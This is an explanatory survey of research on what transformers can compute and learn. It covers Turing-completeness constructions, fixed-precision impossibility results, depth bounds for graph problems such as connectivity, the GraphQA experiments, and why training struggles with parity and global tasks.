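Li and Wang (2025) prove in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that neither the number of parameters nor the precision has to grow. They simulate a Turing machine indirectly, through a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. At each step, the Post machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and can add one at the back.

A Post machine can store a Turing machine's tape by treating the queue as a circle. When the head writes a symbol and moves right, the Post machine removes the old symbol from the front and adds the new one at the back. When the head moves left, the symbol it needs is at the back, so the Post machine has to cycle through the whole queue once. Simulating a Turing machine run of t steps on s cells can therefore take on the order of t × s steps.

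The transformer's window is the queue, with the oldest token at the front and the newest at the back. Each token records a tape symbol and the machine's state. Li and Wang show that constant-size transformers with a window of order s can solve exactly the decision problems that Turing machines solve with order s cells, if s is at least the input length. If the simulated machine is universal, one set of sizes is enough for every computable function, with the program supplied in the prompt.

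The window still grows, so Cui and colleagues count this as a scaling family too. The positional encoding has to change with the window, but an explicit formula gives the change and the other parameters stay fixed. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2026), Li and Wang reduce the number of tokens needed for each machine step from order s to order sᶜ, where c can be arbitrarily small if the model has enough heads and layers, but the window is still of order s. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) shows that sliding-window transformers can be Turing-complete without positional encoding.

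The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Li and Wang's window serves the same purpose as the appending manager's queue, and the queue's length sets the limit in both cases. Li and Wang count the queue as part of the transformer, while Cui and colleagues put it outside and let the transformer read two of its tokens at a time.

### Fixed precision and unlimited length

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a single softmax transformer could do with an unlimited context window. The transformer uses rotary positional encodings, a common scheme in which the match between two tokens depends on sines and cosines of their distance multiplied by fixed frequencies.

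At finite precision, these encodings repeat. If the model keeps two decimal places, 2π becomes 6.28 and every frequency is a multiple of 0.01. At a frequency of 0.05, the angle after 628 tokens is 31.4, which is five full turns. Every other frequency also gives a whole number of turns, so a token 3 places back has the same positional encoding as one 631 places back.

The model gives the same answer to a very long sum 1+1+…+1 and to a version with 628 fewer terms, so at least one answer is wrong. In the longer sum, each extra token comes after a huge number of tokens with the same vector and the same apparent position. In each attention head, rounding may turn the extra tokens' weights into zeros, in which case they have no effect. Otherwise, the matching tokens make the softmax denominator too large for the number format, and the paper's rounding rules turn all the weights into zeros in both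 sums. Either way, the final vectors match, so the model generates the same chain of thought for both sums.

So no transformer with fixed precision can add correctly at every length, however its weights were obtained. But the proof guarantees failure only at extreme lengths. By its estimates, this takes about 6.3 million repetitions of "+1" per layer with two decimal places of precision, and can take around 6 × 10¹⁸ with six. A real model may fail at much shorter lengths for other reasons.

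### How much one token can change the output

With unlimited precision the encodings need not repeat, so Qiao and colleagues use a different argument. They prove that changing one token, other than the last, in an input of length n moves the output of an L-layer transformer by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the transformer but not on n.

This happens because softmax attention averages over tokens. In a fixed transformer, the attention scores stay within some range from −S to S, so position j can give any single token a weight of at most e^(2S)/j. After the first layer, the changed token has altered the vector at position j by an amount of order 1/j. The next layer averages over these altered vectors. The sum of 1/j up to n is about ln n, so the change at the last position is of order (ln n)/n. Each further layer can contribute another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues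 also construct transformers that reach this rate, so no tighter bound holds for transformers in general.

For three layers and C = 1, the bound is 0.048 at a thousand tokens and 0.0002 at a million. For 32 layers, a more typical depth for a language model, the bound stays above 1 until the input has about 10⁶⁸ tokens. C can also be very large. If scores reach 10, the limit e^(2S)/j on a single weight doesn't drop below 1 until position 485 million. The bound therefore puts no practical constraint on a deep model with a book-length input.

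As inputs grow without bound, though, it matters for any task in which one token can decide the answer. For example, adding "+1" to the end of a long nested expression that evaluates to 0, such as (((0+0)+0)+0), gives 1, while adding "*1" gives 0. These two inputs differ in only one token, and the model's scores for them converge as the expression gets longer. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no fixed transformer can get all such cases right if the winning token must always lead the runner-up by some fixed margin.

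### The probability-zero theorem

If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the correct token can lead by any amount, however small. For such models, Qiao and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, a randomised training procedure has zero probability of producing a transformer that always gives the machine's exact output.

The proof constrains only the output biases, which are constants that the model adds to each token's score. For a pair of expressions like those above, the correct outputs agree up to some point and then continue with different tokens, a and b. The model must score a higher than b on one input and b higher than a on the other. Apart from the biases, its scores on the two inputs are almost equal, so the difference between the biases of a and b must lie in a narrow interval. Longer expressions make the interval narrower. If the model has to be right at every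 length, at most one difference works, and a continuous distribution assigns any single value probability zero.

One condition of the theorem is that the distribution of trained weights is absolutely continuous, meaning it gives probability zero to every set of weights with zero volume. Qiao and colleagues call this clearly reasonable. It is plausible if weights are real numbers and training begins with random noise, but it can fail even then. With the loss (w − 1)² and a step size of 1/2, gradient descent reaches exactly w = 1 after one step from any starting point. On a computer the condition always fails, because the weights have only finitely many settings. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem doesn't extend to finite precision, where a single successful setting can have positive probability. The theorem therefore describes idealised models, and P2 fails for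 it as it does for the positive results with unlimited precision.

The model's chain of thought must also come from a small set fixed in advance. When one token can decide the answer, the number of permitted chains must grow more slowly than roughly the square root of the input length, which is 100 for 10,000 tokens. A prescribed format for arithmetic, with one operation at a time from left to right, meets this condition. Ordinary prose doesn't, because a model that can word each of 30 steps in two ways already has more than a billion possible chains.

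Finally, the model has to be exactly right on every input of every length. A model that made its first mistake at 10¹⁰⁰ tokens would count as a failure. The proof depends mostly on this requirement and not at all on gradient descent. If a theorist built perfect weights by hand and then added a tiny amount of continuous random noise, the theorem would also give the resulting weights zero probability of being exactly right, provided its other conditions held. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5, however close it comes. This result therefore doesn't conflict with the proof by Jiang and colleagues, which requires only that one suitable setting of the weights exist. The theorem refutes P3 for exact, unlimited computation by idealised models, but doesn't address whether training finds a good approximation.

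### Agents with external memory

Qiao and colleagues also prove a positive result for agents. They define an agent as a loop that calls a decision transformer and an execution transformer and keeps its work in an external memory. The memory holds the simulated tape, with the machine's state written next to the head.

In each round the decision transformer checks whether the machine has halted. If it hasn't, a search tool cuts out the few symbols around the head and passes them to the execution transformer, which applies the transition table and returns the updated segment. Another tool writes the segment back. A machine that runs for t steps takes at most t + 1 rounds. Precision and depth don't depend on the length of the run, and the tools are the same for every machine. One transformer can do both jobs if a special symbol in its prompt indicates which is required.

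This avoids the limits above because the execution transformer never processes more than a short segment. The decision transformer still takes the whole memory as input, though it only has to detect whether a particular symbol occurs. The memory is now the part that grows without limit, as in the systems with external storage that Cui and colleagues discuss. The weights are again set by hand.

To test whether the design helps in practice, Qiao and colleagues gave three trained language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Each model worked both alone and as an agent. Alone, it received the whole expression and could reason in text for up to 1,024 tokens. As an agent, it repeatedly chose an operator and calculated that one operation in a separate call, until a single number was left. The tools only fetched and replaced parts of the expression.

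GLM4.5-air answered 72.92 per cent of the expressions correctly alone and 83.38 per cent as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures of format or length rose from 11 to 90. On expressions with 30 operators, the agents outscored the models working alone by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agents sometimes did no better or did worse, since every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

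The agents could use far more tokens, up to 512 per call. That explains little of GLM4.5-air's result, because at most 11 of the 352 errors it made when working alone came from running out of tokens or breaking the format. The experiment is decent evidence that breaking a calculation into small steps makes trained models more reliable, but it doesn't test the impossibility theorems. An expression with 30 operators is tiny compared with the lengths at which those theorems take effect, so the errors must have another cause, such as what the models learned in training.

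### The objection that every computer is finite

A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, so by the standard that Cui and colleagues apply to transformers, it is a finite-state machine, like every other computer ever built. People still treat laptops as general-purpose computers and call Python Turing-complete, so it seems unfair to apply a stricter standard to transformers.

One reply is that when a laptop runs out of memory, its owner can add a disk and run the same program again, because Python's rules set no limit on memory. Most of the transformer constructions, however, need more precise numbers or larger weights for a longer run, and changing those produces a different model. This reply is weaker against Li and Wang, whose transformer needs only a longer window and a positional encoding computed by a formula.

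Another reply, which Cui and colleagues defend, is that the objection should instead compare the transformer with a processor. A processor alone is also finite, and it becomes a general-purpose computer only with memory it can read and write. The question is then what memory the transformer has.

The objection does refute the claim that a finite system must be weak in practice. A window of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000,000 possible contents. A model with such a window is a finite-state machine, but we can infer almost nothing from that about what it does with inputs that fit in the window. Still, describing a transformer as general-purpose doesn't identify which program a trained one runs.

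### Inputs of bounded length

The negative results don't rule out a transformer that is correct on every input up to a chosen length. Qiao and colleagues cite two proofs that such transformers exist for any Turing machine. One is the low-precision construction by Brösamle and Eckstein. The other, by Yu and colleagues in 2025, uses fixed precision and a chain of thought of constant length, but the depth it needs can grow exponentially with the machine's running time.

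The conclusion of the probability-zero theorem also need not hold once length is limited. Suppose that some weights give the right token a strict lead at every step, on every input up to the limit. There are finitely many such steps, so there is a smallest lead. Because the scores change continuously with the weights, a small enough change to the weights can't overturn even that lead. The correct weights therefore fill a small region with positive volume. A training procedure whose distribution covers that region has a positive chance of landing in it. The argument doesn't determine whether that chance is close to one or too small to matter.

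## Which graph problems fit in how many layers

A transformer may have to be very large to be correct on every input up to a chosen length. For graph problems, theorists have worked out how the number of layers has to grow with the size of the graph. Except where noted, their results are for transformers that answer without a chain of thought.

### Why a fixed number of layers is probably too few

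The circuits that define TC0 are loop-free networks of gates. Each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and in TC0 this depth stays constant as the input gets longer.

Kolaitis and Sengupta outline a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can be simulated by such a circuit. The proof replaces each operation in each layer with a small block of gates. The hardest operation is attention, which averages n numbers of about log n bits each. Majority gates can do this at constant depth and polynomial size, which is impossible with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Each layer therefore becomes a fixed number of gate levels, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of constant depth.

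Connectivity probably doesn't fit into a circuit of this kind. It is one of the hardest problems in LOGSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically with the input. Any program that uses so little memory can be in only polynomially many different situations. With 3 log₂ n bits, for example, the memory has only n³ possible contents. If each situation is a node with an edge to the next situation, the program answers "yes" exactly when its starting situation is connected to the accepting one. A TC0 circuit for connectivity could therefore solve every problem in LOGSPACE, with a little extra circuitry to construct the graph.

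This would make TC0 and LOGSPACE the same class. Most complexity theorists believe TC0 is smaller, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC0 might even equal PTIME, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. So the claim that no fixed-depth transformer can decide connectivity on graphs of every size depends on the assumption that TC0 and LOGSPACE differ.

If the assumption holds, extra width doesn't help much, but extra layers do. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length, or if it writes a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens.

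### Repeated squaring

Transformers can solve graph connectivity with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, because a single step can join two paths into one twice as long.

Take nine nodes in a row, numbered 0 to 8, with eight edges between them. Breadth-first search from node 0 needs eight rounds to reach node 8. Repeated squaring needs three. Let B₀(i, j) be true if i and j are the same node or share an edge. Each round then applies the rule

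Bₗ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some node k, Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j) are both true.

This method computes powers of the adjacency matrix A by repeated squaring, which gives A², A⁴ and A⁸, instead of multiplying by A each time. It records only whether each entry is positive.

| Squarings | Longest path covered | Pairs that lead to the answer for nodes 0 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 edge | 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and so on up to 7–8 |
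| 1 | 2 edges | 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 0–4, 4–8 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 0–8 |

A path of a million edges takes only 20 squarings, but each squaring takes a lot of parallel work because it checks every combination of i, j and k. There are 9³ = 729 combinations here and n³ in general.

Merrill and Sabharwal build a transformer that does this. Its input is the n² entries of the adjacency matrix, n³ blank tokens as working space, and the two marked nodes. The first 17 layers identify which pair or triple of nodes each position represents and set up B₀. The next two layers perform one squaring. In the first, the blank position for (i, k, j) fetches the values for (i, k) and (k, j) and checks that both are true. In the second, the position for (i, j) attends to the blank positions for every k and checks whether any of them found both values true. The model runs this pair of layers ⌈log₂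 n⌉ times, and a last layer looks up the entry for the marked nodes.

The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 26 for the nine nodes in a row. A model that applies the same layers repeatedly in this way is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer can do the same with a separate copy of the layers for each repetition, so the formula also gives the graph sizes that a fixed depth can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for any graph with up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for graphs with up to 2.1 billion.

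The construction is less practical than these figures make it look. A graph with 128 nodes needs about 2.1 million blank tokens, and one with 2.1 billion nodes would need around 10²⁸. The construction also uses hard attention, and some of its heads attend to later positions, which a decoder's heads can't do. The construction does show that depth isn't the obstacle for graphs of ordinary size.

### Attention as communication between machines

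Another way to count layers comes from massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of large computing clusters. Many machines each hold a small part of the input. In each round, every machine can run any computation on its own data and then exchange a limited amount of data with other machines. Theorists measure an algorithm by its number of rounds because communication takes most of the time.

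In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that transformers and such clusters can simulate each other. An algorithm with R rounds becomes a transformer with R + 1 layers, and a transformer with L layers becomes an algorithm with a number of rounds proportional to L. Attention delivers the messages, and the computation at each position does the local work.

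Their definition of a transformer lets the network at each position compute any function of its vector, however complicated, and limits only how much information can pass between positions. This makes their lower bounds stronger, because a real transformer can do less. But the vectors have to be much narrower than the input is long, or one position could collect the whole graph and solve the problem on its own.

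A known cluster algorithm finds the connected parts of a graph in a number of rounds proportional to log D, where D is the largest diameter of any part, so a transformer can do this with order log D layers. A huge graph may therefore need few layers if all its paths are short.

The accompanying lower bound depends on another unproved assumption, the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. Suppose a graph is either a single ring of N nodes or two separate rings of N/2 nodes each. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so looking at a small neighbourhood isn't enough to tell which graph it is. With six nodes, the two graphs are a hexagon and the pair of triangles on which the degree rule fails. The conjecture is that a cluster of machines with small memories needs at least order log N rounds to tell the two cases apart.

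If that is right, any transformer that decides connectivity for graphs of diameter up to D needs at least order log D layers, as long as its width times its number of heads stays somewhat below D. The proof also requires D to be at least some fixed power of the input length. This bound is more precise than the argument from TC0, which implies only that depth has to grow, but it covers only narrow models. It also leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give the exact number of layers needed for a particular graph. Ye and colleagues later showed that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle diameters up to 3ᴸ, but no larger.

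### Depth in trained transformers

Two experiments tested whether trained models need the depth that the theorems predict. Both used tasks with long chains of steps rather than graphs.

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers to follow a chain of lookups in a string. Each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a has a b after it, and the b before that one has a c after it, so two hops lead to c. They prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, because short chains of lookups can be joined into longer ones, as paths can.

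The experiments used models with two to six layers, trained on strings of 100 letters and chains of up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for four hops, five layers for eight hops, and six layers for 16 hops, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled those in the proof.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to track the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. For each depth from six to 24 layers, they measured how far into a sequence the best model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. The trained models needed 4.8 extra layers to double this distance, while Merrill and Sabharwal's most efficient construction needs four. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven positions.

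These results are good evidence that expressivity and learning are linked, since the theorems predicted the pattern as well as its direction. Merrill and Sabharwal go further and write that the models have learned a construction that needs about as much depth as theirs. The accuracy figures are compatible with that, but a different procedure might need about the same depth. The researchers also kept only the best of several training runs for each size, so the fit shows what training can achieve, and a typical run may do worse.

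### Three classes of graph problem

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) sorts graph problems into three classes, using an improved version of the link between transformers and parallel computation. The table gives transformer sizes that are sufficient for each class, ignoring constant factors. N is the number of nodes plus the number of edges, and ε is any fixed positive number.

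| Class | Examples | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | counting nodes or edges, checking whether an edge exists, finding a node's degree | 1 | log N |
| Parallelizable | connectivity, checking for a cycle, finding a minimum spanning forest | log N | N^ε, with extra blank tokens for some tasks |
| Search | shortest path, diameter, reachability in a directed graph | log N | N^(1/2 + ε) |

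For N = 1,000,000, log₂ N is about 20 and the square root of N is 1,000, so the theory allows much wider models in the search class. Whether search problems need that width is an open question.

The parallelizable problems are grouped together because a parallel algorithm for any one of them gives one for each of the others with only a fixed number of extra rounds. So if the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true, the lower bound for connectivity applies to the whole class, and narrow transformers need at least order log N layers for every problem in it, even with polynomially many blank tokens.

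Sanford and colleagues also prove, without relying on a conjecture, that a transformer with one layer can't decide connectivity unless its width times its number of heads grows almost in proportion to N. The proof uses a graph with a start node, an end node and r possible routes between them. Each route has two edges in the middle that may be present or missing. One list of r bits records which routes have the first of these edges, and another does the same for the second. The start and end are connected exactly when both lists have a 1 in the same place. For example, the lists 101 and 110 both have a 1 in the first place, so the first route is complete.

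In a single layer, the position that gives the answer receives one weighted average from each head, so all the information about the first list has to fit into a few numbers per head. Any two different first lists must produce different numbers, because if they differ in place i, a second list whose only 1 is in that place makes one of the two graphs connected and the other disconnected. The heads together therefore have to pass on at least r bits, where r is almost a third of the number of nodes. Each complete route has only four edges, so the difficulty comes from the amount of information rather than from long distances.

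### The GraphQA experiments

Sanford and colleagues then trained models on GraphQA, a set of questions about random graphs with 5 to 20 nodes. Their main model was a decoder with 12 layers and about 60 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on either 1,000 or 100,000 examples per task. They also fine-tuned T5, an existing language model with 11 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples.

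For comparison, they trained graph neural networks, which pass messages only along the graph's edges. Such a network needs eight rounds to move information from one end of the nine-node row to the other, while a transformer can move it between any two positions in one layer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the message-passing network (MPNN) representing the graph networks.

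| Task | Class | 60M transformer, 1,000 examples | 60M transformer, 100,000 examples | MPNN, 1,000 examples | Fine-tuned 11B model, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | retrieval | 100.0 | 100.0 | 19.4 | 100.0 |
| Edge count | retrieval | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.2 | 45.0 |
| Edge existence | retrieval | 67.6 | 96.1 | 69.2 | 100.0 |
| Node degree | retrieval | 31.5 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 68.8 |
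| Connectivity | parallelizable | 92.9 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| Cycle check | parallelizable | 97.1 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Shortest path | search | 57.4 | 97.1 | 66.8 | 92.8 |
| Triangle counting | separate | 33.4 | 40.5 | 30.6 | 26.0 |

With 100,000 examples, the message-passing network improved only slightly on connectivity, to 94.4 per cent, and reached 72.6 per cent on shortest path, and the 60M transformer overtook it on both tasks. The network stayed ahead on node degree, with 99.8 per cent, and on the cycle check, with 100 per cent. Sanford and colleagues explain these results by the fact that each node in the network receives information only from its neighbours, which limits what the network can compute but makes local properties easier to learn from few examples.

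Graph problems that need fewer layers in theory aren't always easier for a transformer to learn. Finding a node's degree takes one layer in theory, yet the 60M transformer was right less than a third of the time after training on 1,000 examples. It did much better on connectivity, which needs more layers. That comparison isn't quite fair, because a degree is a number and connectivity is a yes-or-no question. But triangle counting and shortest path both have numerical answers, and they show the same mismatch. In theory, order log log N layers are enough to count triangles, fewer than for shortest path. Yet after training on 100,000 examples, the transformer got only 40.5 per cent of the triangle counts right, against 97.1 per cent of the shortest paths.

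On the shortest-path task, the 60M transformer trained on 100,000 examples scored higher than the 11B model, which had far more training overall but saw only 1,000 examples of the task. This contradicts Sanford and colleagues' suggestion that the results support their theory because only the large pre-trained model came close to a perfect score. A lack of examples explains the small model's earlier failure better than a lack of parameters.

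The graphs were also easy in ways that matter for the theory. They had about 12 nodes and 37 to 40 edges on average, so most pairs of nodes were probably only a step or two apart. Most pairs must also have been connected, so a model that always answered "connected" would have scored well. One of the weaker graph networks scored 83.8 per cent with both 1,000 and 100,000 examples, which may be little better than always giving that answer.

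The cycle check has a similar problem. Any graph with at least as many edges as nodes contains a cycle, so a model could have answered correctly for most of these graphs by comparing the two counts. Sanford and colleagues note that the shortest cycle was a triangle in all but 3.2 per cent of the 1,000 graphs they examined. The graphs used to prove the lower bounds have very long cycles.

"The model has learned the algorithm" can mean four things, and a GraphQA score can directly support only one of them, accuracy on the training distribution. It can't establish full correctness up to 20 nodes, because there are about 10⁵⁷ graphs with 20 labelled nodes and the test set has 500. A score of 98 per cent refutes full correctness, since the model got some valid graphs wrong. The score also can't identify the steps the model takes. Sanford and colleagues caution that "expressivity does not imply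 learnability" and call for broader experiments on how performance changes with model size.

### Running textbook algorithms in a loop

Repeated squaring is very different from the searches that programmers usually write. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, show that a looped transformer can run those textbook searches too. They set the weights by hand, and the model repeats the same layers until a stop flag switches on.

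The model's working data form a table with one row per node. Each row records, for example, whether the search has visited that node. An extra row at the top holds general variables such as the current node. The graph is kept outside the table as an adjacency matrix, and some attention heads multiply their attention weights by this matrix. When attention selects the current node, the multiplication returns a list of its neighbours.

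In this design, breadth-first search takes 17 layers, depth-first search takes 15, and Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths when edges have different lengths, takes 17. A single 19-layer model can run any of the three, depending on its input. The number of parameters stays the same for every graph. These results don't conflict with the TC0 bound, because the number of loops grows with the graph. Finding the next node to visit already takes a number of loops proportional to the number of nodes.

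Precision sets the limits. To test whether c is less than d, the model computes

(φ(d − c) − φ(d − c − ε)) / ε,

where φ replaces negative values with 0 and ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the result is 1 ("true") for c = 3 and d = 4, and 0 ("false") if the two values are swapped. For c = 3 and d = 3.05 the result is 0.5, which is neither. Differences smaller than ε can therefore derail the algorithm.

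To choose between two values, the model subtracts a large constant Ω from the unwanted one and replaces the negative result with 0. This fails if a value is larger than Ω. Both searches give each node a priority that depends on when they reach it, so Ω also limits the number of nodes.

The labels that tell nodes apart also limit the size of the graph. They are points on a circle, so if neighbouring points are an angle δ apart, there is room for about 2π/δ nodes. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis used δ = 0.01 in their tests, which allows for 628 nodes. On a larger graph, the model may give a wrong answer or never stop.

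Within these limits, the models were right on all 32 test graphs for each algorithm. The graphs had 64 nodes each and came from CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms. The models were not trained, so their perfect scores confirm P1 for this architecture but provide no evidence for P3. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis expect gradient training to have trouble finding such weights, because the comparisons need very steep functions. Their architecture also differs from that of a chat model, which receives a graph as text and has no adjacency matrix built into its attention.

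### What a lower bound rules out

The constructions leave open whether training will find the weights, but a lower bound rules a solution out for every training method.

The one-layer result is a good example because it doesn't depend on any conjecture. Suppose a layer has 12 heads, and each head passes on 64 numbers and a softmax total, all with 16 bits. Then roughly 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits at most about the first list of edges can reach the answer, so the model must fail on some graph with about 37,000 nodes. Fixing this requires changing the model, such as by adding layers, width or a chain of thought.

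This is the soundest use of expressivity theorems in predicting what trained models will do, but the model might still be right on almost every graph of that size. The bounds for deeper models also depend on unproved conjectures and leave out constant factors. None of them applies to a 12-layer transformer on graphs with 20 nodes, so they can't explain the errors in the GraphQA experiments, or why a 12-layer model needed so many examples to learn a node's degree, which one layer can compute.

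## Why gradient training can miss a solution the network can represent

P3, the premise that training finds suitable weights if they exist, can fail even when the architecture has more capacity than the task needs. Gradient descent improves a model only if small changes to its weights lower the loss. For some tasks, almost no small change lowers the loss until the model is already close to a full solution.

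### Parity and sensitivity

The most studied example is parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s). Recurrent networks learn it easily and also handle strings longer than those they were trained on, but transformers struggle. Transformers can compute parity, since Chiang and Cholak built one by hand in 2022 that does, but they found that ordinary training could not reach their solution in practice.

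*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty to how strongly the answer depends on each bit. The paper measures this by average sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. For strings of 100 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority (whether there are more 1s than 0s) has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a single bit matters only when the count is nearly even. Reporting the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Transformers learn the last two tasks well.

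Attention computes averages, and flipping one bit in a string of 1,000 changes the share of 1s by only 0.001. To compute parity, the network has to turn this difference into the opposite answer. It can do this with very large weights or with layer normalization, a standard step that divides the entries of each vector by their standard deviation. When the entries are almost equal, the divisor is tiny, so small differences become large. Hahn and Rofin prove that parity requires larger weights or more of this magnification as strings get longer. The same magnification also applies to small errors in the weights.

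Their main theorem concerns what happens when all the weights of a trained model shift slightly in a random direction. They call the average squared change in the output the sharpness. For a model that outputs +1 or −1, on very long inputs of n bits,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the model's width).

For parity the first term is always 1. A model that outputs 0 for every string also has a squared error of 1, so even a tiny shift in the weights ruins the answers if the strings are long enough. The weights that compute parity therefore lie at a minimum of the loss that gets narrower as the strings get longer. For majority the first term is about 0.08 at 100 bits and 0.008 at 10,000, and keeps falling, so the theorem implies no minimum sharpness.

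Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length in the models trained on parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose in those trained on less sensitive tasks. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped when the loss suddenly fell during training. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and co-workers that links low sensitivity to flatter minima for non-Boolean functions as well.

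In another experiment that bears directly on P3, Hahn and Rofin drew random functions on 10-bit strings and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the models behaved like functions with lower average sensitivity than the true functions. Training thus favoured the less sensitive of the functions that fitted the data.

The successful runs also show that gradient training can find parity on short strings. The theorem is about the limit of very long inputs and covers only encoders, in which every position sees the whole input. It describes the loss surface, not the path training takes across it. It therefore explains well why parity models break down on longer strings, but explains less well why training sometimes fails on short ones.

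### Tasks that need a global view

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a different obstacle, which is that a model may have to combine many tokens before it has any information about the answer. Their main example, the cycle task, uses the same two kinds of graph as the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. Half of the graphs are a single cycle of 2n nodes, with two marked nodes on opposite sides, and half are two cycles of n nodes, with one marked node in each. The model receives the list of edges and has to decide whether a path joins the marked nodes.

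The cycle task is designed to remove shortcuts. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but apparently by using clues such as the nodes' degrees. In the cycle task, every node has two neighbours whatever the answer, so counting how often each node appears in the list of edges doesn't help.

Looking at a few edges doesn't help either. With n = 3, the graph is a hexagon or two triangles, and it has six edges in both cases. In both graphs, six of the 15 possible pairs of edges share a node, and the positions of the marked nodes relative to the two edges follow the same distribution. A difference appears only with three edges, which can form a triangle in the two-triangle graph or connect the marked nodes in the hexagon.

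In general, any n − 1 edges look the same for both answers. Even n edges are rarely enough to tell the answers apart. When n = 7, seven edges picked at random form one of the two short cycles about once in 1,700 draws. When n = 20, twenty random edges do so about once in 69 billion draws.

Abbe and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number k for which some set S of k token positions satisfies

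I(X_S, token counts; Y) ≥ 1 / (a polynomial in n),

where X_S stands for the tokens at those positions, Y is the answer, and the mutual information I measures how far the tokens and counts reduce uncertainty about the answer. The cycle task has a globality degree of at least n. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing exactly when the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow.

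In their experiments, the number of training steps rose steeply with n for models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters. With 512 new graphs at every step, the smallest model failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 steps, or 51 million graphs. At n = 7, the graphs have just 14 nodes, and the longest distance between two nodes is seven. A lack of depth is an unlikely explanation, because the simplified transformers of Ye and colleagues can handle that distance with two layers.

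Abbe and colleagues prove the negative half of their conjecture only for a variant of the task, in which the graph has either one cycle of 3n nodes or three cycles of n nodes. The edges run between successive groups of three nodes. If the edges between one pair of neighbouring groups are removed, the remaining edges have the same distribution whether the graph has one cycle or three. The proof assumes random starting weights, random positional encodings, attention in both directions, a polynomial number of training steps, and limited precision or noise in the gradients. Under these conditions, gradient descent does not beat guessing by any useful margin as n grows. Abbe and colleagues note that a well-chosen positional encoding, or masking that hides later tokens, could make some high-globality tasks learnable.

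A task can have low globality but high sensitivity. Parity over all the bits has the highest possible sensitivity, but its globality degree is as low as possible because the number of 1s determines the answer. The globality conjecture therefore implies that efficient training can make at least some progress on full parity. If the parity is instead taken over a hidden subset of k bits, with k at most half of the total, the token counts no longer help and the globality degree is k. Either high globality or high sensitivity can make a task hard to learn, so the two theories explain different failures.

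### Which scratchpads help

A chain of thought, or scratchpad, extends what a transformer can compute, but whether it helps in training depends on what the examples contain.

Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad agnostic if the model can write anything on it and the loss depends only on the final answer. They extend their negative theorem to this case, again for the variant of the cycle task. The scratchpad doesn't help because, until the model writes useful steps, the final answer carries almost no information about which tokens would be better. This result is for models trained from scratch. A pretrained language model may write useful steps from the start, and Abbe and colleagues leave such models to future work.

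In an educated scratchpad, the designer chooses the intermediate steps and trains the model on every one. Suppose a graph has the edges a→x, x→q, q→a, n→y, y→t and t→n, listed in a jumbled order, and the question is whether a path leads from a to t. The model follows the edges from a and writes "a, x, q, a, no", because the search has returned to its start without meeting t. To write each node, the model only has to find the edge that leaves the current node. This reduces the globality degree to 3, and the trained transformer learned the task easily as the graphs grew. The same method works for parity. If the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new token depends only on the previous result and one more bit. Hahn and Rofin found that the sharpness of such parity models stayed low even at around 300 bits.

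However, correct steps in training did not guarantee that a model learned a general procedure. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on 40-node graphs that required 10-step searches, then tested it on graphs of the same size that required 20 steps. The model soon reached perfect accuracy on the 10-step searches but failed on the 20-step ones.

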